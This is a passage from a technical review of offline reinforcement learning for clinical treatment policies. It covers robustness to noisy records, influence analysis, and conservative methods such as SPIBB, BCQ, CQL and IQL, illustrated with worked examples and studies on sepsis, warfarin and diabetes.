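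The choice between the LSTM and the GRU is more worrying because there is no clinical reason to prefer either. It also changed the effect of other choices. Four-hour steps led to more high vasopressor doses with the LSTM but more high fluid doses with the GRU. Changing one setting at a time can therefore miss some of the policy's sensitivity.

The policies from different seeds used vasopressors differently but had similar estimated values, much as in the invented example above. Lu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm cannot determine which of these policies is better.

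Their comparison probably understates the disagreement about individual patients. If $p_0(a)$ and $p_1(a)$ are the shares of recommendations for treatment *a* under two policies, the flip rate is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|p_0(a) - p_1(a)\right|$$

but it can be much higher. In the invented example, this lower limit is zero because the two groups simply swap doses, yet 40% of recommendations change.

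Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same across many versions of a policy and asking experts to check them. The expert check is essential because all the versions can share a mistake. For example, both the LSTM and GRU policies recommended vasopressors for patients with SOFA scores below 5 at five to seven times the doctors' rate.

In *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) report much more stable policies. Their method simulates possible futures for each patient and picks the treatment with the best predicted result. Over repeated runs on the test data, the recommendations agreed 95% of the time for HIV and 93% for sepsis.

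This test was narrower than Lu and colleagues' because its variation came from randomly sampling simulated futures, with no errors added to the records. Even with 93% agreement, the course of treatment may change for many patients. If each decision independently had a 93% chance of agreement, only 39% of patients with 13 decisions would get the same recommendations throughout. Agreement is also more likely when one choice dominates, and this sepsis policy recommended no vasopressor 72% of the time.

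Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) added noise to training records in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*. Their policies gradually reduce the support a patient receives from a heart pump. They fitted a simulator to records from 379 patients and used it to generate 5,000 six-hour records. They then made a second copy with noise in 80% of the steps, trained policies on each copy, and tested them in the simulator without noise.

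| Method | Reward without added noise | Reward with added noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO | 1.108 ± 0.028 | 1.064 ± 0.031 | 4.0% |
| MOPO | 1.059 ± 0.113 | 0.947 ± 0.094 | 10.6% |
| CORMPO | 1.224 ± 0.105 | 1.223 ± 0.106 | 0.1% |

CORMPO, the paper's own method, penalizes states and treatments that are rare in the data. Its measured loss of 0.1% is weak evidence that noise barely affects it, because each average comes from only five seeds. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the difference between its two averages has a standard error of about 0.07, so a true loss of 10% would also fit the results. The evidence of a loss is strongest for MBPO, whose results varied least. The paper tested only one noise level, so its results don't show how quickly performance falls as noise increases.

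### Corruption tests on simulated robots

Researchers have run more detailed noise experiments on simulated robots. These experiments show how much the result depends on the type of error, though their percentages don't carry over to patients.

Yang and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots on data with corrupted states, actions, rewards or next states. The noise was either random or adversarial, meaning chosen to do as much damage as possible. To create adversarial noise, they used a trained Q-function to search for harmful changes to states and actions, and reversed the sign of rewards. They tested every policy in an uncorrupted simulator, with four seeds each. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to expert performance.

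| Method | Score with random errors | Loss | Score with adversarial errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| RIQL | 60.0 | 17.0% | 56.2 | 22.0% |

Random errors barely reduced the performance of behaviour cloning, but its score was already low without them. EDAC, a conservative method that uses many Q-functions, lost over two-thirds of its performance and scored about the same as cloning. When Yang and colleagues varied the share of corrupted steps from 0 to 50% on one robot, EDAC was already highly sensitive at 10% for every type of error except wrong actions.

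The averages don't show how much the effect of noise depends on the type of error. On a one-legged robot, IQL scored 69.7 with noisy rewards but 1.3 with noisy next states. A wrong next state can produce an extreme target for the Q-value, and the usual squared-error fit gives extreme targets great influence. RIQL, the paper's modified version of IQL, uses a fit that limits this influence and makes two other changes. It scored 51.5 with noisy next states.

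Yang and colleagues corrupted states and next states separately. Xu and colleagues point out that in a continuous record, the next state of one step is also the state of the following step. One misread blood pressure in a hospital would therefore affect both steps.

Yang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the value that IQL can lose to corruption. One term of the bound is proportional to

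$$\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

where *N* is the number of recorded steps, ζ is the total amount of corruption and *M* measures coverage. If a hospital collects more records with the same error rate, ζ grows in proportion to *N* and this term doesn't shrink.

Adversarial errors are meant to approximate the worst case, but no single attack is guaranteed to find it. Reversing the rewards did less damage to EDAC than random reward noise on all three robots. On one of them, EDAC scored 57.3 with reversed rewards and 4.3 with random noise. Hospitals seldom face deliberate attacks on their records, but random noise alone is too mild a test because real errors can correlate with treatment or severity. Unmeasured confounding needs a separate sensitivity analysis.

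Xu and colleagues studied corruption and small datasets together. They used 10% of the data for one group of tasks, 1% for another, and all of it for a third group whose datasets were already small. With random errors, CQL averaged 3.8, RIQL 29.3 and behaviour cloning 31.1. A Decision Transformer, which uses supervised learning to predict actions from past events and a target reward, averaged 45.1, and their modified version, the Robust Decision Transformer, averaged 57.8. These final scores combine the effects of noise and lack of data. To separate the two, researchers need to train on the same small datasets without the added errors.

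One of the Robust Decision Transformer's modifications could be risky in medicine. It permanently replaces a recorded action with the model's prediction when the two differ too much. An unusual treatment in a hospital record may be a charting error, but it may also be one of the few real examples of an alternative to usual care.

Newer robotics papers mostly extend the same design. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) again corrupts 30% of the data, with both random and adversarial errors. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) studies policies that keep learning by trial and error, with corruption rates of 30% before that phase and 50% during it. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaces 20%, 30% or 40% of actions with random ones. In its maze task, the existing method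 ReBRAC did better at milder corruption and the paper's own method did better at 40%, so a test at only one level could have favoured either method.

### Finding the records that matter most

Influence analysis removes one record at a time and measures how far the estimated value of a policy moves. If $\hat v$ is the estimate from all the records and $\hat v_{-j}$ the estimate without record *j*, the influence of that record is

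$$I_j = \hat v_{-j} - \hat v$$

With plain importance sampling, the calculation is simple. For *N* patients, where patient *j* has weight $w_j$ and total reward $G_j$, it is

$$I_j = \frac{\hat v - w_j G_j}{N-1}$$

Suppose the estimated survival rate from 1,000 patients is 0.8, and one survivor has a weight of 200. Removing that patient lowers the estimate by about 0.2, or a quarter.

In fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), removing one step also changes the values of earlier steps, and refitting the model thousands of times would be slow. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) derives exact formulas for the effect of removing a step in two forms of FQE, without refitting. The researchers flag any step whose removal changes the estimate by more than 5% and ask a clinician whether it looks typical.

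They applied this to 6,863 steps from 346 MIMIC-III stays of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded states, so it stayed close to normal practice. Even so, six steps exceeded the threshold, and one of them changed the estimate by 29%. In that step, a patient's blood pressure appeared to drop sharply, but no treatment was given. The patient was alert and had normal urine output, and the intensive-care doctor who reviewed the case suspected a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. When the team replaced the reading with the last normal value, 80 mmHg, the step was no longer highly influential.

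In a second flagged case, treatment seemed to start one step after the patient suddenly got worse. The doctor attributed this to a wrong timestamp. Moving two fluid treatments one step earlier removed the high influence there too.

The team also tested the method on a cancer simulator, where they could calculate a policy's true value. When the method flagged nothing, the estimated value was within 1% of the true one. With too little data, the method flagged a sequence that ended where no similar patient had received the policy's next treatment, and the estimate was off by 38%. In two other tests, a clinician's judgement would have been useful because the flagged steps were typical of patients' responses when the error was 8%, but extreme outliers when it was 23%.

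An estimate can be wrong even if no single record has much influence on it. If 50 records contain the same mistake, removing any one of them may change very little. Which records appear influential also depends on the evaluation method. Three forms of importance sampling picked out different patients in the same simulated data. Researchers should correct all flagged errors, whether those errors help or hurt the new policy, since correcting them selectively would introduce another bias.

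### Checks before training

Noise experiments can require hundreds of training runs, so a quick check of the dataset beforehand is attractive. In addition to their measure of how much treatment varies, Swazinna and colleagues propose comparing the best recorded total reward with the average:

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{\max(R) - \bar R}{\bar R}$$

When this estimated relative return improvement is high, some recorded cases went much better than average, so there may be something to learn from them. The formula requires rewards scaled so that none is negative. The measure is of little use for a dataset whose only outcome is survival, scored as 1 or 0. With 77% survival, for example, its value is 0.30 whether or not the deaths were preventable. It is likely to be more useful for graded outcomes, such as time spent in a healthy glucose range.

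In hospital data, charting errors can inflate Swazinna and colleagues' measure of treatment variety, because a wrongly charted dose looks like a different decision. The dataset then seems more informative than it is. They also tried to measure what share of the possible range of states a dataset covered, but found no correlation with performance. None of these measures detects wrong entries. To find those, researchers need a second source, such as repeated readings or an infusion pump's log.

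### What a simulator adds

Researchers can only estimate the loss of value $L(\varepsilon)$ from hospital records. In a simulator, they can measure the true loss and compare the corrupted records with a perfect copy.

In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) build artificial tasks around a known best policy, so they can calculate how far each decision falls short of it. They can also test policies at measured distances outside the range of states seen in training. However, these tasks don't model patients, and the experiments used online learning.

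A simulator fitted to patient records is more realistic, but the values it gives are true only inside the simulator. Tumay and colleagues had few records of unstable patients on low pump support, so the simulator's predictions for those patients are extrapolations. A policy that looks robust in the simulator could still fail in a hospital.

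## How does conservative learning work?

Suppose the records contain 404 patients in the same state. Of these, 400 received treatment A, and 80% of them survived. The other 4 received treatment B, and all of them survived. Ordinary Q-learning picks B because its average outcome is higher. But even if B's true survival rate were also 80%, there would be a 41% chance that all four patients survived.

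A more cautious rule subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of patients grows, such as 0.5 divided by the square root of the count. A then scores 0.8 − 0.5/√400 = 0.775 and B scores 1 − 0.5/√4 = 0.75, so the rule picks A. Researchers call such a score a lower confidence bound and the general approach pessimism or conservative learning.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) describes an asymmetry that supports caution. Because a policy chooses the treatment with the highest estimated value, one badly overestimated treatment is enough to mislead it, while underestimating a poor treatment does no harm. But caution can also rule out the better treatment. If B really saves everyone, the cautious rule leads to 20 avoidable deaths in every 100 patients, and offline learning can't discover the mistake because it never tries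 B again.

### Lower confidence bounds

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, apply this idea to a sequence of decisions. Their algorithm starts at the last decision and works backwards. At each decision it estimates the value of every treatment, subtracts a penalty Γ for uncertainty, and picks the treatment with the highest result. It then uses that reduced value to estimate the values at the decision before it, so a treatment also loses value if it leads to states with few records.

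A single decision is enough to show why this works. Let *q*(*a*) be a treatment's true value and $\hat q(a)$ its estimate, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty Γ(*a*). If *a*\* is the best treatment and *â* is the one with the highest lower bound, then

$$q(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat q(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat q(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; q(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

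The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty for the best treatment. If A is best, that is 0.05, and if B is best, it is 0.5. It doesn't matter how few records the other treatments have. Over *H* decisions, Jin and colleagues' bound adds up the penalties along the path of the best policy π\*:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Gamma(s_1,a_1) + \Gamma(s_2,a_2) + \dots + \Gamma(s_H,a_H)\right]$$

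Here 𝔼 is the average over patients treated under π\*. The bound holds only if the penalties are large enough to cover the errors. A penalty of 0.5/√*n* is too small. Under Hoeffding's inequality, covering both treatments with 95% confidence requires a penalty of about 1.5/√*n*, and a larger one if there are more states and treatments.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express the same idea through coverage. Their *C*\* is the coverage coefficient *C* for the best policy alone, so coverage of the other policies doesn't matter. If the records cover the best policy poorly, a pessimistic algorithm can still compete with the best of the policies that the records cover well.

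For *S* states and *N* recorded steps, their bound on the loss is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}}$$

With γ = 0.99, the discount term alone multiplies the bound by 100,000. For 750 states, 180,000 steps and *C*\* = 2, the bound is about 9,100, but no policy can score above 100 if the reward at each step is at most 1. The bound shows what the loss depends on, but it can't be used to certify a hospital policy.

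Copying doctors' most common choice can work better than pessimism. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that it does for a single decision in a single state, if doctors already choose the best treatment more than half the time. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time, the chance that they give it to no more than half of 400 patients is below 3 in 10,000.

Jin and colleagues don't require the records to cover every treatment, but they assume that the outcomes come from the decision process the algorithm is trying to solve. Nothing else that influenced the doctor's choice can affect the outcome once the recorded state and treatment are taken into account. Hidden confounding breaks this assumption. If doctors gave a drug to 400 patients who looked worse than their charts suggested, the drug will seem harmful, and a penalty based on 400 records will be far too small to cover the error.

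### SPIBB: copy the clinicians when records are scarce

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) doesn't penalize rare treatments. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, set a minimum count $N_\wedge$ for each pair of state and treatment. Below it, the new policy keeps the clinicians' probability:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) \quad \text{if } n(s,a) < N_\wedge$$

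The remaining probability goes to the treatment with the highest Q-value among those with enough records. With a minimum of 20 records, the policy in the opening example gives B to 1% of patients, as the doctors did, and A to the other 99%. If no treatment in a state reaches the minimum, the policy copies the doctors there completely.

This version would keep giving B to 1% of patients even if all four had died. A variant allows the policy to use a rare treatment less often than the doctors did, but never more often. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that the variant performs better in experiments but lacks the original's safety proof.

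The proof compares the new policy with current practice instead of the best possible policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value falls short of the clinicians' by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \hat\Delta$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and treatments, and $\hat\Delta$ is the improvement estimated from the records. A higher minimum count shrinks the first term but leaves fewer places where the policy can improve on the clinicians.

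The bound is again far too loose for practical use. One of Laroche and colleagues' tests used a grid with 25 squares, four moves, γ = 0.95 and a maximum score of 1. With a minimum count of 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound's first term is about 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every pair of square and move.

The experiments give better evidence of safety. Laroche and colleagues ran tests on the grid and other small problems, repeating the learning 100,000 times with a new dataset each time, and averaged the results of the worst 1% of policies. On the grid, ordinary learning improved on the existing policy on average, but its worst policies were catastrophic, sometimes even with large datasets, because some moves appeared in the data only once or twice. SPIBB's worst policies were almost always at least as good as the existing one. The exceptions occurred when the minimum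 count was low and the dataset contained only ten runs through the grid.

SPIBB was less useful when the existing policy was poor, because copying it limited improvement on small datasets. The theory also assumes that the existing policy is known. A hospital has to estimate it from the same records, and the estimates are least precise for rare treatments, where SPIBB copies the existing policy.

Other methods build pessimism into a model of how patients respond to treatment. For example, MOPO, one of the methods in Tumay and colleagues' heart-pump experiment, learns a simulator from the records and lowers the reward for simulated steps where its predictions are uncertain. These methods depend on uncertainty estimates that correctly identify where the simulator's predictions are poor.

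### BCQ: exclude unusual treatments

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts which treatments the maximum can select. In the simplest version, from *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018), the maximum covers only treatments that appear in the records for that state. This removes extrapolation error, but a treatment qualifies with just one recorded case, so B would be selected in the opening example.

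Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proved that this version performs at least as well as the policy that produced the data, but only where each treatment always has the same result in a given state. One case is then enough to show what a treatment does in that state. Patients in the same recorded state can respond differently to the same treatment, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

Hospital studies with a fixed list of treatments usually need the version in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019). It trains a model $G(a \mid s)$ of the behaviour policy, as in behaviour cloning, and allows a treatment only if

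$$\frac{G(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} G(a' \mid s)} > c$$

The policy picks the allowed treatment with the highest Q-value, and the learning targets use the same restricted list. A threshold *c* of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 gives imitation. The paper used 0.3.

In Ji and colleagues' sepsis example, doctors gave the most common treatment 161 times and the aggressive one 6 times. The ratio is 0.04, so BCQ would exclude the aggressive treatment, which had passed the AI Clinician's five-record filter.

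BCQ outscored every other offline method in the paper on all nine Atari video games. In most games, however, it only matched the program that had generated the data, with that program's deliberate random moves removed. The paper describes this as closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) modifies BCQ to handle the irregular intervals between clinic visits in warfarin dosing.

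### CQL: lower the values of unusual treatments

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every treatment on the list but changes the Q-values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. For each recorded state, the penalty is

$$\alpha\left[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \hat\pi_b(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)\right]$$

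Here α is the penalty weight, not the learning rate, and $\hat\pi_b$ is the share of recorded choices that went to each treatment. The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so it lowers high Q-values. The second term raises the Q-values of treatments that doctors often chose.

In a table of Q-values, it is possible to work out the exact effect. Let *y*(*s*,*a*) be the average learning target for a treatment, which at the last decision is just the average outcome. Let $\mu(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}$, which gives most weight to the treatments with the highest Q-values. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

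$$\alpha\left[\mu(a \mid s) - \hat\pi_b(a \mid s)\right] + \hat\pi_b(a \mid s)\left[Q(s,a) - y(s,a)\right] = 0$$

and therefore

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left[\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)} - 1\right]$$

In the opening example, A and B are tied when μ is 0.5 for both. At that point B loses 49.5α and A gains about 0.5α, so the original gap of 0.2 disappears when α is 0.004. CQL picks A if α is larger than that and B if it is smaller.

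The correction depends on each treatment's share of the patients, not on the number of patients. If the records contained 40,000 patients on A and 400 on B, with the same survival rates, the switch would still come at 0.004. CQL with a fixed α is therefore no more cautious with a small dataset than with a large one. More data make the average outcomes and shares more accurate but don't change the penalty. The calculation is exact only for a table. With a neural network, dataset size can also affect how well the network fits, but the penalty still has no term for dataset size.

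CQL can trust too little evidence or reject a well-supported treatment, because its penalty depends on a treatment's share of the patients in a state rather than their number. If a state has two patients on different treatments, each treatment has a 50% share and gets the same penalty. If one patient survives and the other dies, CQL picks the survivor's treatment, however large the penalty weight α is. In a very large dataset, CQL can reject a rare treatment even after hundreds of successes, because its share is small.

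Kumar and colleagues' theory implies that α should decrease as the number of records grows. If α is large enough, there is a high probability that CQL's estimate of the policy's value is no higher than the true value. The α required is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so it is a tenth as large with a hundred times as many records. In the example, reducing α from 0.01 to 0.001 would change the choice from A to B, which the larger dataset supports. But for tasks with a fixed list of actions, Kumar and colleagues set α by hand.

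The lower bound applies to the policy's average value, not to each Q-value, so common treatments can end up with values that are too high, as A does here. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, without estimation error, the amount by which CQL underestimates a policy depends on how far the policy's choices differ from the recorded ones, and is zero when they match. Kumar and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse CQL's policy can perform than the one that produced the data. That bound tightens with more records, even though the penalty doesn't depend on how many there are.

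CQL can still be useful with little data. When trained on 1% of the recorded play from five Atari games, it outscored two methods without a conservative penalty in all five games, and when trained on 10%, it outscored both in three.

### IQL: learn only from treatments in the records

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the Q-value of a treatment that a patient didn't receive. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with a separate function *V*(*s*), which they fit to the Q-values of the recorded treatments by minimizing

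$$\left|\tau - \mathbb{1}[u<0]\right|u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

This is expectile regression. With τ = 0.5, it weights errors in both directions equally, and *V* is the average over recorded choices. A higher τ gives more weight to treatments with values above *V*, so *V* moves towards the best recorded treatment. In the opening example, *V* is 0.802 at τ = 0.5, 0.805 at 0.7, 0.817 at 0.9 and 0.899 at 0.99.

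IQL then fits the Q-values to the target *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) with an ordinary squared error. Kostrikov and colleagues keep the two fits separate because applying the expectile directly to individual outcomes would make a treatment look good when a patient was merely lucky. The squared error first averages over patients, but with only four patients that average may also be high by chance. As τ approaches 1, *V* approaches B's value of 1, so IQL can still suffer from maximization bias among treatments that appear in the records.

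The last step is weighted imitation. The policy copies the recorded choices, each weighted by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. When β is 0, this is behaviour cloning. With β = 3, the policy in the example gives B to 1.8% of patients, compared with 1% in the records. B becomes the more likely choice only when β exceeds 23.

### A low count or a low share?

Lower confidence bounds and SPIBB are sensitive to how many patients received a treatment, while BCQ, CQL and IQL are sensitive to how often doctors chose it over the alternatives. The difference shows if the opening example has 100 times as many patients, with the same survival rates and the same share of patients on each treatment. All 400 patients on B then survive, so B is almost certainly better if there is no confounding.

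| Method and setting | 400 on A, 4 on B | 40,000 on A, 400 on B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | B | B |
| Lower bound, penalty 0.5/√*n* | A | B |
| SPIBB, minimum count 20 | A for 99% | B |
| BCQ, threshold 0.3 | A | A |
| CQL, α = 0.01 | A | A |
| IQL, τ = 0.7, β = 3 | A for 98% | A for 98% |

Buckman and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, between penalizing uncertainty and penalizing distance from the recorded policy. They show that methods that penalize distance may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. In their small grid experiment, with datasets of up to 200,000 steps, such a method did not approach the best policy as the data grew, while one that penalized uncertainty did.

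Methods based on shares are common because they are easier to combine with neural networks. Hardly any two patients have exactly the same 48 measurements, so counting requires first deciding which patients are similar enough to count together. Laroche and colleagues used distance between states in their neural-network version, which works only if nearby states really are alike. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues thought no adequate measure of uncertainty existed for neural networks.

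A low share can also contain information that a count does not. Doctors may avoid a treatment because they know it is dangerous, and the few patients who received it may have been unusually fit. Staying near common practice gives some protection against that kind of confounding, unless common practice is harmful.

### Choosing the settings without patients

Each method has at least one setting that controls how far the policy can depart from current practice.

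| Setting | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the lower-bound penalty | Ordinary learning | Picks the treatment with the most records |
| SPIBB's minimum count | Ordinary learning | Copies clinicians' choices |
| BCQ's threshold *c* | Ordinary Q-learning | Picks the most common treatment |
| CQL's penalty weight α | Ordinary Q-learning | Picks the most common treatment |
| IQL's expectile τ | Values the average recorded choice | Values the best recorded choice |
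| IQL's weight β | Copies clinicians' choices | Picks the highest Q-value |

The choice of setting can greatly affect the results. Laroche and colleagues also tested a method that subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely recorded actions. On their grid, a penalty weight of 0.003 worked very well on average, though some policies learned from small datasets were still catastrophic. At 0.002 the method behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 it stayed where the data were plentiful instead of moving towards the goal. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high expectile reduced IQL's total score by 16.2%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an expectile of τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and limiting the effect of noise.

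Several settings depend on the reward scale, so researchers can't simply copy them from another paper. If survival scores +100 and death −100 instead of 1 and 0, CQL's switching point in the opening example rises from 0.004 to 0.8. For IQL, the β at which B becomes the more likely choice falls from 23 to about 0.12.

In a game or a robot simulator, researchers can run the policy trained with each setting and keep the best. Buckman and colleagues point out that this requires new interaction with the environment, which offline learning does not allow. In a hospital, it would mean trying the policies on patients. The learned Q-values can't be used to compare settings instead, because a higher α in CQL directly lowers them and a higher τ in IQL raises them.

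That leaves off-policy evaluation as the way to choose how cautious the learning should be, but it is least reliable for the policies that differ most from the doctors' choices. The least cautious settings tend to produce those policies, so choosing the setting with the highest estimate can bring back the overestimation that conservative learning is supposed to prevent.

SPIBB's minimum count is the easiest setting to choose in advance because it corresponds to a margin of error, which a clinical team can judge without testing any policy. At 80% survival, 20 independent patients give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and 100 give about 4. But with 180,000 recorded steps, at most 1,800 of the AI Clinician's 18,750 state-treatment pairs could have 100 records each, and SPIBB would keep the clinicians' probabilities for all the others.

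## Does conservative learning give more reliable policies on clinical data?

Conservative methods should help most when a dataset is small and the decisions in it vary in quality. Fatemi and colleagues tested this idea most directly, but on a toy grid instead of patient data. They compared their version of BCQ with two non-conservative methods, DQN and its double Q-learning variant (DDQN).

### A toy grid and a real drug

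On the grid, a program had to reach a goal square worth 10 points, and it lost 3 points for crossing the third row anywhere but the last column. The team created datasets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 recorded steps. In each dataset, 25% of the choices were second-best and another 10%, 25% or 50% were random. They trained each method with nine random seeds and tested it from ten starting positions.

On small datasets, BCQ scored far higher than DQN and DDQN, especially when more of the recorded choices were good. More data helped DQN and DDQN, but at best they matched BCQ. Extrapolation error would produce this pattern, because a dataset of mostly good choices has few examples of bad ones to correct an overestimate of their value. DQN failed in a similar way in the EpiCare simulator when it learned from the simulated doctor's records.

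Learning a policy is much easier on the grid than in a hospital. The grid has 36 open squares, four directions to face and three choices, or at most 432 pairs of state and choice. A dataset of 10,000 steps therefore has about 23 per pair. Each choice also has the same result every time, so a single record is enough to show its effect, whereas six patients surviving is little evidence of what a drug does. The "noise" was poor choices, recorded accurately, with no misread values or missing tests. The team also used 250 further steps to pick the best version of each network, more than twice as many as the smallest dataset contained.

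Fatemi and colleagues then studied warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Too little risks a clot and too much causes bleeding, so doctors measure clotting with a blood test, the INR, and aim for a value between 2 and 3. The records came from four randomized trials and covered 28,444 patients, with about 27 decisions each over 20 months. At each visit the policy could keep the dose or raise or lower it by one of three amounts. The reward was the time the INR spent in the target range.

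DDQN's Q-values exceeded the rewards patients actually received by nearly ten times as much as BCQ's did. Some excess is legitimate, because those rewards came from the doctors' dosing and a better policy should earn more. But both methods learned from the same patients, so most of the difference between them is probably error. BCQ's excess also stayed fairly constant over the course of treatment. An error that is the same for every treatment does no harm, because it doesn't change how the treatments rank.

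The warfarin study shows that overestimation can remain severe with nearly 30,000 patients from well-run trials, and that BCQ reduces it. The study doesn't test small or error-filled datasets, so the evidence on those comes from the grid. Its results for test patients also don't include an estimate of how long they would stay in range under the new policy. The reward had no penalty for a stroke or a major bleed, which ended one record and started another.

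### When doctors mostly leave treatment unchanged

Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, studied records in which the usual choice was often a poor one. The records covered 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit, doctors could leave treatment unchanged, raise or lower current doses, or start a drug from one of ten groups. They left treatment unchanged at 64.0% of all visits, and even at 51.2% of visits where HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose, was above the 7% target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that clinical inertia explains this, meaning a failure to step up treatment because of short consultations or limited expertise.

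The team trained DDQN and CQL with a reward of +1 for reaching the HbA1c target, −2 for a severe episode of low blood sugar and −4 for a complication or death.

| Policy | Same choice as the doctors | Stepped up treatment when HbA1c was above 7% | WIS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | −6.7 |
| DDQN | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.1 |
| CQL, α = 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.7 |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.5 |
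| CQL, resampled records | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.7 |

The most convincing benefit of CQL, which this table doesn't show, is that its policies break fewer safety rules. Nambiar and colleagues checked policies against four such rules, including not starting metformin in patients with very poor kidney function. DDQN broke the rules in 6% to 12% of the cases where they applied, and CQL with α = 1 in 0.3% to 1.3%. Counting these errors requires no off-policy evaluation, so the figures are much more reliable than the WIS scores. A hospital could also block the forbidden drugs, whatever the learning method, but a policy that often breaks the known rules probably makes other mistakes that no rule covers.

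The evidence for better outcomes is weaker. A policy that never changed treatment would agree with the doctors at 64.0% of visits, slightly more often than CQL with α = 1. Frequent "no change" recommendations can also inflate a WIS score by matching the records of patients whose treatment stayed the same for long periods, often because they were doing well. The same kind of selection raised the score of Gottesman and colleagues' policy of never treating sepsis.

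The doctors' scores look wrong too. In a second experiment, on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, survival counted as +1 and death as −1. The doctors scored 0.095, CQL with α = 1 scored 0.175 and the best version of CQL scored 0.210. At the 23% mortality in Choudhary and colleagues' data from the same database, the doctors' average would be 0.54, or about 0.48 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which is well above even the best CQL score.

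The way the team scored the doctors may explain the gap. They seem to have treated every recorded choice as one the doctors were almost certain to make. WIS would then give the largest weights to the patients with the most unusual treatments. Beating such a baseline is not evidence that a policy improves on current care.

### Making rare treatments look common

Nambiar and colleagues' contribution was to resample the records before training so that common treatments appeared less often and rare ones more often. If resampling multiplies a treatment's share of the records by *w*, it divides the main part of CQL's penalty on that treatment by *w*.

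Resampling reduces CQL's bias toward common treatments, but it adds no information. In the earlier example of 400 patients on treatment A and four survivors on treatment B, resampling to 202 records each repeats every B patient about 50 times. The two treatments then have equal shares, and CQL picks B at any value of α, based on four patients. In the most aggressive version for diabetes, the rarest option became 776 times as frequent, so about 77 visits counted as some 60,000.

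After resampling, CQL started a sulphonylurea in 6.9% of patients over 70, against the guideline, compared with 1.3% before. This matched DDQN's rate. Reducing α to 0.1 instead gave a similar WIS score with a rate of 1.6%, so a smaller penalty looks like the safer way to make CQL less conservative. However, CQL with the smaller penalty increased treatment less often than it did with resampling, and which patients would have benefited from the difference can't be determined from the records.

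### Virtual sepsis patients and real insulin decisions

A simulator can test a policy directly, though only on virtual patients. Wang and colleagues compared DQN, CQL and guarded CQL in MedGym, using virtual sepsis patients modelled on MIMIC-III. Guarded CQL adds a penalty for combinations of state and treatment that lie far from the centre of the data. The training records came from policies that had learned by trial and error on each virtual patient. Each patient contributed five stays of 20 decisions.

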